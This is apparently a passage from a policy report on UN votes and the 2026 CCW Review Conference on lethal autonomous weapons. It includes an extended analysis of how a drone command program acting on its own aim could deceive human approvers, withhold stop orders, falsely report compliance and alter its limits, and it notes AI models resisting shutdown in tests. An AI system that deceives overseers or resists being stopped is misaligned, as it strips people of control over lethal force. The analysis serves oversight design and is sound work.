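These votes have not settled how much control people should have. The 2023 resolution lists "the role of humans in the use of force" only as a topic on which governments could send their views. In 2025 members stressed the importance of that role "to ensure responsibility and accountability and for States to comply with international law". They gave reasons for having a human role but did not specify what the person should do, and even an officer who launches a munition and then has no influence over it plays a role in the use of force.

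The phrase is weaker than every alternative discussed in Geneva except "human element", which is equally open-ended. That may explain why governments accepted it so easily. In 2025 they voted separately on 11 of the resolution's 17 paragraphs, but nobody asked for a vote on the paragraph about the role of humans. Nobody contested the paragraph that prohibits states from using weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, a rule states had already accepted in Geneva in 2023.

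Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 resolution mentions human control, intervention after launch or deactivation. The main requests of 2024 and 2026 concerned where and when states should hold talks. The 2025 resolution lists dangers including an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, which could all arise from weapons that work as their users intend. It does not list the danger of a weapon continuing after its commanders order it to stop. However, the December 2025 draft in Geneva, written the same month as the plenary vote, contained a deactivation clause and a rule against systems that change their own missions.

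### Military AI and nuclear command

The Assembly has also voted on military AI more generally. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, championed a resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 and another in 2025. The second passed in the plenary by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions, almost the same majority as for the resolution on autonomous weapons. It covers far more than weapons, including software that helps staff plan or analyse intelligence.

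A 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons received much less support. The committee approved it by 115 votes to eight and the plenary by 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions each time. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States and Russia voted against it in committee. Britain and France joined them in asking for votes on the text.

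Human control over nuclear weapons is one of the few points on which rival powers have agreed. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and it still abstained when the Assembly voted on the subject again two weeks after the meeting.

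The pledge was easier to make partly because it concerns a single decision, which both presidents already reserved for themselves and had good reason to keep. Neither army had to give up a weapon or an advantage in battle. A president also makes this decision far from any jamming and usually has at least a few minutes, unlike in an attack by a drone or an air-defence battery. The statement did not define human control or provide for inspections, so neither side had to reveal anything about its systems.

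The same features limit what it achieves. A president who orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles has formally kept control over the decision. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from the warning system, and Stanislav Petrov was one of the people between that system and the leadership. The Assembly's resolution also covers these steps before the launch decision. Restricting AI there could mean changing equipment that nuclear powers are building or already rely on, which helps explain why so many governments that accept the principle of human control did not support the text.

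### Who is outside the majority

Support in committee has hardly changed over four years, with 164, 161, 156 and 163 votes in favour. The small group of countries outside the majority has changed more, and it includes a disproportionate share of those that make or use advanced drones and missiles.

| State | 2023 plenary | 2024 plenary | 2026 committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
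| United States | For | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against | Against |
| India | Against | Abstained | Not against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
| Ukraine | For | Abstained | Not against |

"Not against" covers a vote in favour, an abstention and an absence.

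Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which all have capable arms industries, voted for the 2023 resolution, so support for rules extends beyond states without such weapons. However, a treaty that only the majority joined would leave out Russia, the United States and Israel, and probably several others that are fighting or preparing for wars with these weapons.

### Do repeated majorities create a norm?

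Some supporters of a treaty hope that the annual votes will gradually establish a rule, even for states that vote against. This is possible in principle because customary law binds states without a treaty. It arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of such a belief, and that a series of them can show a rule emerging, depending on their content and how states adopted them. The Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but the court found that this did not prove a rule, because substantial numbers of states had voted against or abstained.

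The resolutions on autonomous weapons have far fewer opponents than those on nuclear weapons had, but a vote for a report, a meeting or negotiations is not a statement that the law already requires human control. If anything, a call to negotiate an instrument suggests that some of the rules are still missing. The one prohibition in the 2025 text repeats existing humanitarian law. State practice also offers little support for such a requirement, since armies are adding autonomy to their drones.

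The case that the votes have created a political expectation is stronger. Support fell somewhat in 2024 and 2025 as the request became more demanding, but in 2026 the call to negotiate won almost as many votes as the request for a report had in 2023. This suggests that governments did not support the first resolution only because it asked for so little. In Geneva, the number of states declaring themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's rolling text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

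That is still fewer than half the 163 that voted for negotiations in New York. The comparison is imperfect because many of the 163 are not parties to the CCW. But a government can vote to negotiate "an instrument" while hoping for voluntary guidelines, whereas one that accepts a particular draft has to defend its contents.

The Review Conference was an early test of how much this expectation influences the states that reject it. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers led to a watered-down agreement three weeks after the vote. The majority may have made it harder for these states to end the talks altogether, though they had their own reasons to keep the subject in a forum where they have a veto. But the United States, Russia and Israel still opposed binding rules, according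 to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

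## The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026, less than three weeks after 163 states had voted in New York for negotiations, and ended after 4 a.m. the following Saturday. The expert group's mandate was about to run out, so governments had to decide what should follow it. They gave the group two more years to turn the September elements into an instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

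### What governments proposed

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest timetable, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that November. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of discussing them all again first, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). About a dozen states supported this deadline during the conference. Løvold reported that Stop Killer Robots also campaigned for it and said states should reject any mandate not aimed at a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources".

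Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower plan on 23 October, under which states would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Britain, France and Germany were willing to start negotiations but wanted to leave the legal status of the result open.

The United States proposed a non-binding text. Under its working paper of 4 November, the expert group would have until the end of 2029 to write a first version and until the next Review Conference in 2031 to report. American officials argued that governments could update such a text as technology and tactics changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. They also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also resisted binding limits, arguing that existing law already covers these weapons.

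The American point about ratification has some merit, since the protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to come into force after states adopted it. But if states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028 and it took as long, it would come into force in 2031, the year the American plan would have ended. States can also update a protocol, as they did in 1996 with the one on mines.

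| Proposal | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### A conference without an agenda

Before delegates could discuss any of this, they argued about who could speak. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer, like the ICRC and the campaign groups. The day before the opening, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak. The dispute disrupted the first day, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons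 treaty* (Arete News, 2026).

Russia blocked the agenda that Monday, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings later in the week. The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules. They also failed to agree on the opening part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the main purpose of a review conference.

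Procedure had already become an obstacle at the CCW. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The meeting's president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short, and delegations skipped the general debate.

A procedural objection lets a government in the minority take up time without arguing against human control of weapons. In November, such objections also helped move the talks into closed meetings, where the public could not see who objected to what. The final document does not name the states that blocked the agenda and rules.

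The parties could reach a decision on autonomous weapons without an agenda. They bargained informally and adopted a final document by consensus at the end of the week.

### How the mandate lost the word "negotiate"

Schialer's plan had the support of a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not accepted. Løvold describes how the text then changed:

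| Stage | What the group would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or alternatively "consider and formulate"; a protocol, or alternatively an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on a protocol, then on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol", then on one without that presumption |
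| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The "framework protocol" confused delegates, because the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. It lasted only a few hours.

The two o'clock version was close to what Britain, France and Germany had wanted, since it provided for negotiations without committing states to a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Either way, the other delegations had to choose between making another concession and going home without a mandate.

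Much of this account comes from closed meetings, and Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome. The exact order of the drafts is hard to check. But Reuters also reported that Russia's opposition weakened the result and that negotiators spent hours overnight on a few words.

Treaty supporters also had a veto, but none used it, although Stop Killer Robots had advised them to reject a mandate of this kind. As in September, they had more to lose than their opponents if the talks ended. One diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

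### What the parties decided

The parties instructed the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. Using the September elements as its basis, the group will set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice, and consider whether that law needs codifying or developing.

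In its report, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a "binding protocol". Governments that want a treaty therefore need consensus twice, first within the group on the recommendation and then among the parties to accept it.

The group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year, first on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties that November, and the group will report to their 2028 meeting. 日本時事新聞 gives an estimated cost of $348,700 for ten days of meetings. The parties also agreed to add one full-time post to the small office that supports the convention, because they expect more work.

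The parties have asked the group to "elaborate" before. In 2021 they asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 to "formulate" a set of elements. The task has grown from possible measures to parts of a text and now to a whole instrument, although states have never agreed to call the work a negotiation. The group will have 20 days for the instrument, compared with 30 for the elements.

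The conference also formally endorsed the September elements, according to 日本時事新聞, whose account draws on the adopted version of the final document. The endorsement gives the elements the political backing of the convention's parties as well as that of the expert group, but does not make them law.

The fate of the deactivation clause was uncertain in September. 日本時事新聞's summary of the elements includes a measure to make the weapons capable of being stopped or neutralised as far as feasible, so some form of the clause survived.

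#### Does "elaborate" rule out a treaty?

The verb probably matters less than the willingness of the main powers. In December 2002 the CCW's parties told an earlier expert group to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions, without specifying that it would be binding. A year later they adopted it as a protocol, the convention's most recent. A mandate that leaves the legal form open can therefore lead to a treaty if nobody objects strongly enough to block it.

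Long negotiations can also end without an agreement. According to a United Nations record, Austria noted with concern in 2006 that the Review Conference had failed to agree on a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines "after five years of intensive work". The autonomous weapons talks currently look more like that case, because the United States has proposed a non-binding text and Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate".

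### Progress or failure

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and evidence that diplomacy can still produce results in a divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry described a "significant step forward" and a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

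Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also spoke of a "significant achievement". But she acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, given António Guterres's hopes for a binding agreement in 2026, the Associated Press reported. On the more hopeful view, the mandate keeps a treaty possible because it names a binding protocol as one outcome the group can recommend.

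The ICRC called the lack of a clear negotiating mandate a missed opportunity but saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. It also cited a newer reason for urgency, indications that AI can act beyond the control of the people who develop and use it. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

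The conference produced no commitment to binding rules, as the critics say, but the group's new mandate goes further than the 2023 one. The group must now produce a complete text and address what legal form it should take, though it may not settle that question. If the members cannot agree on a recommendation by 2028, the consensus rule gives the parties no other way to decide.

### The count of 98 states

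Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same list as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a broader category. A government that is open to negotiating may not have decided which rules it would accept or whether it would join a treaty.

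The figure also can't be compared directly with the campaign's August count of more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). That is a more specific commitment than supporting a binding instrument in general, so the increase to 98 does not show that more than twenty governments changed position in the autumn.

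Press reports said that about 100 countries backed binding rules. This is consistent with the campaign's count of 98, but the reports may have relied on that count. If all 98 states are parties to the CCW, they make up 77 per cent of its 128 members. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of the other 30 could still block an agreement.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. States have twice used such a process after failing to get a ban in Geneva.

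In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of the following year. At the final talks in Oslo, delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

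The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. The 2006 Review Conference did not agree to negotiate one, so Norway began separate talks, and more than 100 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The treaty had 112 parties in 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026).

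#### What the two bans achieved

The members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The treaty was one cause, along with the end of several wars and donors' funding for clearance, which the treaty helped to direct. Members of the cluster-munitions treaty have destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained almost 180 million small bombs.

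The bans also affected some countries that did not join them. The United States signed neither treaty, but hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991. In 2016 the American company Textron stopped making cluster munitions, citing falling orders and the political climate. A manufacturer has fewer customers when more than 100 countries refuse to buy its product, and banks may become reluctant to finance the company.

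This influence weakened when governments thought they needed the weapons. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines in 2024. Mine casualties have risen again, largely because of fighting in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. Several of Russia's neighbours have decided to leave the mine treaty, so even states that have joined a treaty may leave it when they face a serious threat.

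#### What such a treaty could do here

A treaty written outside the CCW could include provisions that a few governments have blocked in Geneva. Its members could adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, or restore the rule against making and selling weapons that no army can use lawfully. They could also require an abort command wherever a radio link is feasible. If the treaty covered exports, companies in member states would have to obey these rules even when selling to countries that had not joined.

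A treaty separate from the CCW could not bind the United States, Russia or Israel. 日本時事新聞 argues from Japan's point of view that a protocol without the major powers would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. In 2024 the Japanese government wanted "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones and emphasised the participation of countries with advanced technology. Supporters of such a treaty can reply that the CCW has not yet restricted the major powers either.

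Autonomous weapons would also be harder to ban than mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers blow them up, but an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, which an army could remove before an inspection and reinstall afterwards. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have no simple equivalent to the destruction of stockpiles, the clearest success of both earlier treaties.

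Many armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, whereas drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and autonomy helps them get past jamming. Campaigners against mines could also show the public thousands of people who had lost limbs. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no comparable evidence, although public opinion seems to favour limits. Løvold cites a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, ran the poll with the polling firm Dynata.

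Alliances create another difficulty. The cluster-munitions treaty allows members to fight alongside countries that still use the weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar clause to attract NATO members, but allied headquarters now share data and targets. If Germany joined and the United States did not, a German officer might help run a network that passes targets to American autonomous drones. Negotiators would have to decide how much of that work to allow.

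States could also adopt a treaty through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three. Such a vote gets around a veto on the text, but the treaty binds only the states that choose to join.

The value of a separate treaty would depend more on which of the 98 states joined than on how many. If Britain, France, Germany and South Korea joined, the rules would apply to major arms manufacturers and to armies that expect to use these weapons. A treaty joined mostly by states without such weapons could still set a standard, but would change little on the battlefield at first.

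Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons do not have to wait until 2028. Canada's process for the mine treaty took 14 months from the invitation to the signing, so a similar one that started in early 2027 could finish before the expert group reports. But supporters would first have to agree among themselves on how much human control to require, whereas the mine treaty's supporters already knew what they wanted to prohibit.

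## Could people still halt a weapon system that turns against its orders?

States wrote their proposals on human control to keep attacks lawful, not to stop weapons that act against their orders. Some of the proposed safeguards could do both, and a hypothetical case helps show which ones.

### Two hundred drones and an order to stop

An army launches 200 small armed drones from a single site to search for enemy tanks. They all run the same software, and a command program on the ground assigns each one a search area and relays the commander's orders. The drones fly at 100 km/h and must end their mission after 30 minutes. Ten minutes after launch, the two sides agree to a ceasefire. The commander orders every drone to stop, but some or all of them carry on.

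Drones could stop following orders because of a fault, a lost radio link, an enemy who has taken control, or software that pursues an aim of its own. Operators may be unable to tell these causes apart at first, because in each case the drones do not respond.

| Safeguard | Malfunction | Lost radio link | Capture by an enemy | Defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval before each attack | Usually works, unless the person accepts the machine's error | Works: no approval can arrive | Fails if the enemy can send approvals | Works only if the software cannot fire without approval or mislead the approver |
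| Supervisor's veto | Works if the fault does not affect it | Fails | Fails if the enemy controls the link | Fails if the order passes through the software |
| Limits on time and area | Work if the clock and navigation do | Work | Fail if the enemy can reset them | Work only if the software cannot alter them |
| Deactivation clause | Depends on the mechanism the designer chose | Works only if the mechanism is automatic | Depends on who can use or block the mechanism | Works only if the mechanism is separate from the software |
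| Self-destruction by timer | Works if the timer is separate from the fault | Works, but only when time runs out | Works unless the enemy disables it | Works only if the software cannot reset it |

#### Malfunction

If a programming error makes a drone discard any message that arrives while it is tracking a tank, a supervisor can't veto the strike. If the drone needs human approval to fire, the same error prevents the strike, because the drone discards approvals as well as stop orders. Requiring approval helps less when a faulty classifier labels a bus as a tank, since the person may believe the label, as the Patriot crew believed their screen in 2003.

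The time limit still holds if its clock is independent of the faulty code. A deactivation command can get through if it has its own route, such as a second receiver that cuts power to the motor. A self-destruct timer with its own circuit would also work. One working safeguard is normally enough, because a fault is not a deliberate attempt to evade safeguards.

#### Lost radio link

If the enemy jams all 200 drones, the stop order never arrives and a veto achieves nothing. Drones that need approval for each attack hold fire, because no approval can reach them either. Otherwise the commander has to rely on the limits set before launch. In 30 minutes at 100 km/h a drone can travel at most 50 km, so every drone stays within a 50 km radius of the launch site, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. But 20 minutes remained when the commander gave the order. That is enough for a drone to fly another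 33 km and attack someone after the ceasefire. (These figures use speed over the ground. A steady tailwind of 20 km/h would extend the radius to 60 km.)

A drone with only a 30-minute timer would satisfy the deactivation clause that the CCW GGE on LAWS drafted in December 2025. A stricter design would make each drone land or destroy itself after one minute without contact, which would end the attack soon after jamming began. But the enemy could defeat all 200 drones by jamming them for a minute, so few armies would want this design.

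#### Capture by an enemy

An intruder who gets into the command program can send orders that the drones accept as genuine. They can approve attacks, cancel the stop order and move the search area to the army's own base. A rule that only a human may change the mission doesn't prevent this, because the intruder is human. The drones have to check, usually with a secret digital key, that an order comes from an authorised person. If all 200 use the same key, an enemy who recovers one crashed drone may be able to command the others.

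Limits that nobody can change after launch would confine the damage, but they would also prevent the commander from extending a search even when there is good reason to. Self-destruction can keep a drone out of enemy hands. But an off switch creates a new vulnerability, because anyone who learns the deactivation code can disable the whole fleet with one message. The expert group's guiding principles and the American directive both address hacking, so existing standards deal better with an enemy taking over a weapon than with a weapon that turns against its orders.

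#### Defection

Now suppose the command program keeps trying to destroy as many tanks as possible despite the ceasefire. The person approving each attack relies on the map and video it supplies, so the program could mislead them. If only a software setting prevents it from firing without approval, it could also skip that step. The supervisor's veto is weaker still, because the stop order goes through the program, which could withhold it and falsely report that the drones had landed.

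The 50 km limit holds only if the program cannot alter it. If the program changes the flight time from 30 minutes to two hours, the radius becomes 200 km and the area 16 times as large. A battery that runs flat after 30 minutes enforces the limit whatever the software does, but with a three-hour battery, the limit depends on the software. A self-destruct timer would also work if the crew set it before launch and it had no connection to the drone's computer. Neither the December draft nor the American directive requires that kind of separation.

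These limits also apply to only one flight. If the program controls automated launchers, it can send more drones when the first ones run out of power. It can't do so if people still change the batteries and load the warheads, because they can refuse.

### When all the drones fail together

Suppose an army launches 200 drones, and tests show that a drone fails to obey a stop order 1 per cent of the time. If the drones fail independently, about two will carry on. The army can prepare for this, for example by keeping a few interceptors ready.

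The same 1 per cent could also be the chance of a fault that all the drones share. They run identical code and receive the same order at the same moment, so whatever makes one fail may make them all fail. In the extreme case, there is a 99 per cent chance that every drone stops and a 1 per cent chance that none does.

| Outcome | Drones fail independently | Drones fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that carry on | 2 | 2 |
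| Chance that all of them stop | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that more than six carry on | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 carry on | Practically zero | 1% |

Most of the time, the army is better off with drones that fail together than with drones that fail independently, because the stop order usually halts every drone. But one time in a hundred, the army loses control of all 200. The average failure rate doesn't show this difference because it can be the same for both kinds of drones.

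Ordinary software sometimes fails on many machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Drones that turn against their orders would probably do so together too, because copies of one program have the same goals and are likely to respond alike to the same situation.

National weapon reviews can miss a failure that affects many weapons at once, because reviewers examine one type of weapon at a time and ask whether an army could use it lawfully. If testers fly a single drone 1,000 times and it disobeys orders ten times, they know its failure rate, but not whether the rest of the fleet would have disobeyed on the same occasions. To find out, they would have to fly many drones together and vary the conditions the drones share, such as the time signal, the map and the latest update.

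Different types of weapon may also share software. Suppose an army's drones, robotic boats and ground vehicles all use one command program, and three separate reviews each find a 1 per cent failure rate. A planner who assumes the three types fail independently will expect all three to disobey together once in a million times. If the fault is in the command program, they will disobey together once in a hundred times. The reviews could miss this even if each was done properly, because nobody was assigned to review the three types together.

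An army could buy half its drones with software from another supplier. If the two programs failed independently, the chance of losing all 200 drones would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the chance of losing at least 100 would rise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50, and the army would have to maintain two systems. The army could also install each update on a few drones first and wait before updating the rest.

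### How the standards could help anyway

Safeguards installed for other reasons can also help people stop a weapon that acts against its orders. An officer assigned to judge the risk to civilians may also notice that the drones have stopped responding. A second radio channel that engineers added against jamming also gives the commander a way to bypass the command program. If lawyers limit the search to 30 minutes because civilian traffic may change, that also limits how long the drones can act against orders.

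Several measures that states discussed in Geneva fit this argument. An army that carried out all the measures listed in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) would have a chain of command outside the machine, fixed limits and an off switch.

The draft text of July 2026 also called for testing in "realistic and variable" conditions, and the ICRC urged states to keep this requirement. Such tests are more likely to reveal a shared fault than repeated flights over the same range. They might also reveal a system that disregards orders, if testers gave it an order that conflicted with its task.

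Human-control standards that require people to approve targets or supervise weapons also lead armies to keep recruiting and training those people. An army that stopped doing so could not quickly replace them if it found that its software was unreliable.

The main reply is that engineers who protect a machine against accidents can assume the fault will not search for a gap in the protection, but a capable program pursuing its own aim might. If it could persuade the officer that nothing was wrong, it would not have to defeat the second channel as well, and could keep operating at least until the timer ran out. This reply applies most to supervision that relies on the program for its information and least to simple physical limits, such as a small battery.

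### Why they might not be enough

The opposite argument is that the standards are meant to uphold international humanitarian law (IHL), and a drone that ignores the ceasefire order may still attack only tanks, which are military objectives. Under the December draft, states were to investigate incidents that "may involve violations of IHL", so a weapon that disobeyed without any apparent breach of that law might not trigger an investigation. The draft also called for a new review when a modification significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. A manufacturer could argue that an update to how drones handle stop orders does neither.

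Lawyers can reasonably argue that commanders who cannot stop a weapon cannot cancel an attack that becomes unlawful, so losing control of it is a legal problem even before it hits the wrong target. An army that knew its drones might ignore orders would also have difficulty complying with the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. But the ban offers little protection if the army has no reason to suspect that its drones might ignore orders.

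Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text dropped earlier references to the weapons' design and development, and to traceability and explainability. This makes the text weaker on disobedient weapons, because only designers can build in an independent off switch, and investigators must be able to trace what a system did to tell a defecting drone from a faulty one. National weapon reviews still cover development, but only to check legality.

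#### Software and equipment outside the rules

The standards mostly concern weapons that select and engage targets, but a defecting system might cause harm in other ways. A logistics program could send batteries to drones that ignore orders and withhold fuel from the units trying to stop them. A program that runs the army's jammers could block the stop order. A police drone that ignored its orders would also fall outside the CCW.

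On Sari's reading in EJIL: Talk!, the group's broad characterisation could cover the command program. If it does, states would have to apply the control measures to that program as well as to the drones.

If a command program directed 200 drones, people would still have to decide what the off switch should stop. If the commander shuts down only the program, the drones may continue with their last orders. Shutting down only the drones may not be enough either, because the program may launch others. The deactivation clause was drafted for a weapon that is a single object with one switch.

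States could use a treaty to address some of the other omissions. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that a treaty could cover development and production as well as use, and apply to law enforcement as well as war. Even such a broad treaty would probably leave out logistics software, because governments would be reluctant to subject so much of their military computing to outside rules.

#### Who decides what control means

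Governments also have wide freedom to choose the form of control. Under either Russia's or Turkey's reading of the September text, both recorded in United Nations transcripts, an army could launch the 200 drones with no way to recall them.

However, governments have a stronger interest in weapons that obey orders than in most other things an arms treaty might require. A ban means an army must give up a useful weapon, but no commander wants drones that ignore orders. A state may therefore do more than the treaty requires. But it may not see the risk, or may accept it because a separate control channel adds weight and cost and a rival's drones fly without one.

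The problem of a stop order that has to pass through the disobedient system is easier to solve, because engineers can connect a separate receiver to the motor or the weapon's firing circuit. States could require this with a one-sentence rule that the means of stopping a weapon must not depend on the software it stops. The rule would fix the most obvious weakness in a single drone, but stop orders could still be jammed, the deactivation code would still need protection, and the rule would be hard to apply to a command program that runs on many computers.

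### How realistic is defection?

Some AI researchers see autonomous weapons as part of a wider danger of losing control over AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that AI systems with undesirable goals could deploy weapons autonomously in an open conflict, and that giving AI access to weapons would merely continue the existing trend towards automating military activity. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put more weight on competition, which can lead militaries to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. On their account, armies can lose control without anyone choosing to give it up, because each hands over one more decision to keep up with faster rivals.

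Others think the danger is remote. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that by far the most speculative risk they discussed was catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions. They argued that organisations would not give a system control over important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones.

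In controlled tests, AI models have sometimes resisted being stopped. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a weapon could turn against its orders, but these models are much more general than the software that steers a small drone towards a tank. An army can also keep such models away from its firing controls, although American commanders already use one to help rank targets.

The argument that a system must prove reliable before people trust it is sound for a hospital or a bank, which can usually wait. It is weaker for an army at war, which may field software after weeks of testing because its soldiers are dying without it. Even a system that has long obeyed orders may never have been ordered to abandon a mission that was going well.

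States can adopt the less demanding safeguards before settling this dispute. A separate timer, for example, also protects against malfunctions and lost links, which do happen. Excluding general AI from military command would demand far more of states, so the case for it depends much more on how likely a system is to turn against its orders.

### Checking that people are in control

If states agreed to keep people in control of each attack, they would want to know whether others were complying. A Lawfare article describes the difficulty of verifying how armies use autonomous systems as "one major impediment". It cites a UN report of March 2021, which alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that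 Turkish systems could have the technology. Film of the attack would not settle whether the drone acted autonomously, because an autonomous drone can look the same as a piloted one.

Inspecting the drone itself would not help much either, as Gubrud and Altmann (2013) explained in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Inspectors could easily check a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, since most have no room for people. But if a treaty allowed remote control and prohibited autonomous attack, an army might convert a permitted weapon into a forbidden one with a software switch. They considered it "virtually impossible" to prove that software contains no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive. In September 2026, Turkey insisted that nothing in the group's report required it to share source code, which suggests they were right about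 how states would react.

#### A sealed record of each decision

They proposed checking human decisions instead of software. Their scheme is for remotely operated weapons and works as follows:

1. The operator's console records the video and other data that the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands to select and attack the target. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
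2. A sealed device calculates a "hash" of this record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone later changes even one bit. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to inspection.
3. The glass box stores the hash with the time of the command. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires and receives the hash from the console.
4. The state keeps the full record, and inspectors periodically collect only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack.
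5. If an attack looks suspicious, inspectors ask the state for the record. They check that it matches the hash and that the command came before the shot.

A state can therefore give evidence of human control without publishing its tactics or source code. But a hash only shows that nobody has altered the record since the device sealed it, not that the operator understood the picture or spent more than a few seconds on it. Gubrud and Altmann also acknowledged that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult.

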